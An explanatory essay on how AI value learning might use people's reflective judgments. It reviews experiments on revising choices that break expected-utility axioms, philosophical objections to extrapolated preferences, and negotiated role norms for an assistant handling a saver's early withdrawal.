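Armstrong suggests training a system to recognise the emotions and stories that people care about before letting it learn from what they say about their values and about one another's statements. In later work, he also used people's preferences about their own preferences to help settle conflicts among their wants. He concedes that all this still amounts to people answering questions, and that different cultures would resolve the conflicts differently.

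### What people do when asked to reconsider

Experimenters have mostly tested how reflection affects choices between gambles. Leonard Savage violated his own sure-thing principle in 1952 when the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices between gambles. After reflecting, he changed one of his choices and concluded that he had corrected an error.

Slovic and Tversky doubted that other people would follow him. In 1974 they gave 29 people the same kind of problem, showed each person an argument against the choices they had just made, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, but a later repeat at a German university, with 147 people and real money, gave a similar result. There, 60 people broke the principle before the arguments and 61 did afterwards.

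Many of them were different people, though. Of the original 60, 32 switched to obeying the principle, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it. At first, violations in the direction Allais had defended as reasonable were about as common as violations in the opposite direction. After the arguments, the split was 50 to 11. Reflection seems to have removed many choices that nobody defends while strengthening a pattern that has a defence. (Nobody heard an argument for the opposite pattern, which presumably helped.)

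Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before showing them any gambles. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule illustrated with coloured circles. They could have the rule applied to a choice or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their earnings. About 85% chose to have a typical axiom applied. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered each rule's opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". Only about 10% accepted these.

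Participants then chose among gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. People who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers showed the endorsers each conflict between an axiom and their choices, and let them drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or do nothing.

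| Rule | What it requires | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice every time | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a result that both options share | 41% | 0% | 55% |
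| Independence | Keep your preference when both options are mixed with the same third gamble | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of reaching every prize level | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six | | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| The opposite rules | | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people either did both or changed something but stayed inconsistent. When people resolved a conflict with a real axiom, they kept the axiom almost four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the judgment of the people who make them, though they decline to say this of violations in general. For independence, the axiom at the centre of the dispute over expected utility, people changed their gambles in about a third of violations and changed nothing in nearly half.

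Some people may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. The share left alone rose from 31% at people's first opportunity to revise for a given axiom to 40% at their last, although that difference could also be due to chance.

### Insight or obedience?

Someone who changes a choice to fit a rule may have seen the sense in the rule, or may just be going along with the experimenter. To separate these explanations, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, compared how often people revised their choices to fit a sensible rule with how often they revised them to fit its opposite. If the sensible rule prompts no more revisions, the revisions are poor evidence that people saw the sense in it. Reanalysing the data one axiom at a time, they found a clear difference only for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

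The strongest example is independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people. When people's gambles violated the rule they had endorsed, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time, whether that rule was independence or its opposite. The study also found no clear difference for consistency, but this means little because there were only seven violations of the opposite rule to compare.

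Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The gap is convincing, but both figures were lower than in the laboratory, where they were 71% and 17% by the same measure. Just over half of the online participants endorsed the opposite rule at the start, so many of them probably misunderstood it or weren't reading closely.

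Bayle and colleagues think that people who keep violating independence are mostly rejecting it. They also suggest that people may fail to see how a complicated rule applies to their choices. The difference matters a great deal for an assistant, because people who understand independence and reject it have a considered attitude to risk, while those who cannot see the conflict have yet to reflect on it.

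Scores on a test of careful thinking don't settle whether violations of the independence axiom are errors. In the online study, people with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the axiom more often than they dropped it (36% versus 17%). People with above-average scores split about evenly (27% versus 30%). If violations were simple reasoning errors, one would expect the more careful thinkers to side with the axiom more often.

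### When the reasons for breaking a rule are visible

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the earlier design made the axioms look too good by showing them beside absurd opposites. They dropped the opposite rules, called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule, and laid out the gambles so that people could see what they might miss by choosing either one. Endorsement of dominance was 83%, close to the 90% that Nielsen and Rehbeck had found, but endorsement of transitivity was 68% rather than 83%, and endorsement of branch independence was 40% rather than 82%. The two teams also described the rules differently, so the labels and the missing opposites may not explain the whole difference.

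In one pair of gambles, both offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Dominance requires choosing the first. The researchers matched the outcomes so that one time in five, the first gamble paid nothing and the second paid €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing that €30 has a reason to choose the second, even though its chance of paying €9 is slightly lower.

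Across 237 people and four axioms, not including independence, a quarter of the records showed a violation that the researchers could clearly classify. They counted 70% of these violations as intentional because the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. They counted the other 30% as mistakes because the person endorsed the axiom and corrected the violation. For dominance, mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

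Each study's design made its result more likely. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revision only to people who had endorsed the rule. Herweg and colleagues included everyone, but classed participants as intentional violators if they kept control at the start, broke the axiom and then changed nothing, even if they had hardly thought about it.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students about a more familiar kind of decision, hypothetical investments for retirement. They showed the students where their answers conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, which they had broken into steps small enough to seem self-evident, and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted all the axioms better except one related to regret.

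The study had a practical purpose, which Kimball (2020) explains in a post about it, *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*. Financial advisers usually find out how cautious a client is compared with other people, but good advice requires a number. Suppose shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than a safe bond, with a standard deviation of 20%. A standard formula for the fraction of savings to put in shares divides 0.05 by the product of 0.2² and the client's risk aversion. The result is 62.5% if risk aversion is 2 and 25% if it is 5. A client who says only "I'm more cautious than most" could have either level of risk aversion. Reconsidered choices could supply the number, provided that the client's second thoughts are better than the first.

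The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. At least some people see it as a mistake when an irrelevant third option reverses their choice. Participants corrected most of these reversals in the laboratory, but only about a fifth online. Many people keep their preference for certainty in the Allais problem, and many keep their wish to avoid regret. Another experiment tested whether people accept that only the gap between two payments should matter, not how soon they come. Its results were similar to those of the German replication of Slovic and Tversky. This experiment is the closest of the group to the saver's problem, and it suggests that argument alone would not make everyone give up present bias.

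### How far can a person's verdict be trusted?

People's considered judgments may be affected by the same bias they are supposed to assess. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who says "I am not racist" and means it. Asking other people to check the statement brings in their biases as well. The problem is worst for a tendency that nearly everyone shares, because it may be impossible to find judges without it.

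A defender of considered judgments can point out that reflection often brings in facts that the first choice ignored, such as the effect of compound interest. Facts alone do not settle how much next year should matter. But critics who call impatience an error rely on their own reflection to answer that question, so they can hardly dismiss a saver's reflection because the saver is human.

The effect of wording and question order is easier to deal with. A learner could ask the same question in several ways and on several dates, and count only answers that stay the same. If the saver says when making the deposit, when asking for the $500, and a year later that the assistant should refuse withdrawals, the assistant has good grounds to refuse. Many people's answers will change, and the method cannot settle those cases.

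Regret also needs careful interpretation. A saver who keeps the deposit and then loses it when a bank unexpectedly fails may regret waiting, although waiting was sensible at the time. Armstrong separates regret about bad luck from regret about a decision that looked wrong when the person made it. People do not always distinguish the two, and knowing how things turned out can make an earlier risk seem obvious. People also want to avoid regret, as Herweg and colleagues' gambles show. A learner that treats every expected regret as a sign of error would miss that some people make their choices specifically to prevent it.

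Even a lasting change of mind has more than one possible explanation. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, another post from 2017, describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and presses a different button from then on. This behaviour is consistent with the switch forcing the agent to act against its wishes, freeing it from an obligation, or changing what it enjoys. Similarly, an experimenter's argument could pressure people, reveal a mistake to them or give them a new preference.

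Researchers are less likely to mistake pressure for insight if they give people arguments on both sides. In the German experiment, 53% of those given the argument for the sure-thing principle switched to it, while 36% of those given the argument for Allais's pattern switched to that. Some people may have agreed with whatever they read, but that alone would not explain the difference. Checking again weeks later, with no experimenter present, would be a better test, though it could not distinguish an insight from a new preference that had lasted.

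Philosophers raised a deeper problem with extrapolation in the 1990s. David Sobel argued that one person may be unable to appreciate every life open to them, because living one can destroy the capacity to appreciate another. For example, the contentment of a simple life may depend on never having been rich, so someone who tried both might rank them differently depending on which came first. Connie Rosati argued that a version of a person who could take in all the relevant information might have such a different character that the actual person would have little reason to accept the informed version's advice.

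The best reply is to require much less than full information. The saver can judge the withdrawal without knowing what every possible life is like. It may be enough to know what the $500 would pay for, what waiting would bring and how earlier withdrawals turned out. Another reply is Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where extrapolated wishes agree, but it gives the assistant no guidance if better-informed versions of the saver would disagree.

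### Rules for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change with time and context, so a system with broad responsibilities should follow standards suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. On this view, a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards for a good assistant instead of looking for the saver's true preferences.

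In the savings case, the negotiators might include savers, banks, consumer groups and regulators. Suppose they agree that an assistant must state the cost of an early withdrawal and wait a day before paying. It may lock a deposit only if the saver has asked for a lock after seeing the terms, and it may never sell loans using what it knows about a saver's impulses. When our saver asks for the $500 in month 12, the assistant explains that this means giving up $50, waits a day and pays. If the saver had asked for a lock, the assistant would refuse to pay.

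The assistant can do all this without deciding whether present bias is an error. People who disagree about that could still accept the same rules, because a one-day wait gives savers some protection if impatience is a weakness and delays their money by only a day if it is a value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. A developer would therefore ask savers whether a one-day wait is acceptable conduct for an assistant, instead of whether they would like the money now.

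Negotiation also suits concern for status, where individual reflection does not help much. Ana and Ben could each endorse their own wish for status after careful thought and still end up in a contest that leaves both worse off. They can escape it only by agreeing on a limit.

For harder cases, the approach passes the question to the people who set the norms. They have to decide whether new deposits are locked or unlocked by default, and a default one-year lock is hard to justify unless impatience is usually an error. They are likely to share the tendency they are judging, and a bank that earns fees from early withdrawals will have a financial reason to prefer one rule. If savers have little power in the negotiation, the result may serve them worse than a learner's imperfect guess about what they want. But savers could at least read the rule and object to it, which is much harder with a guess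 inside a learning system.
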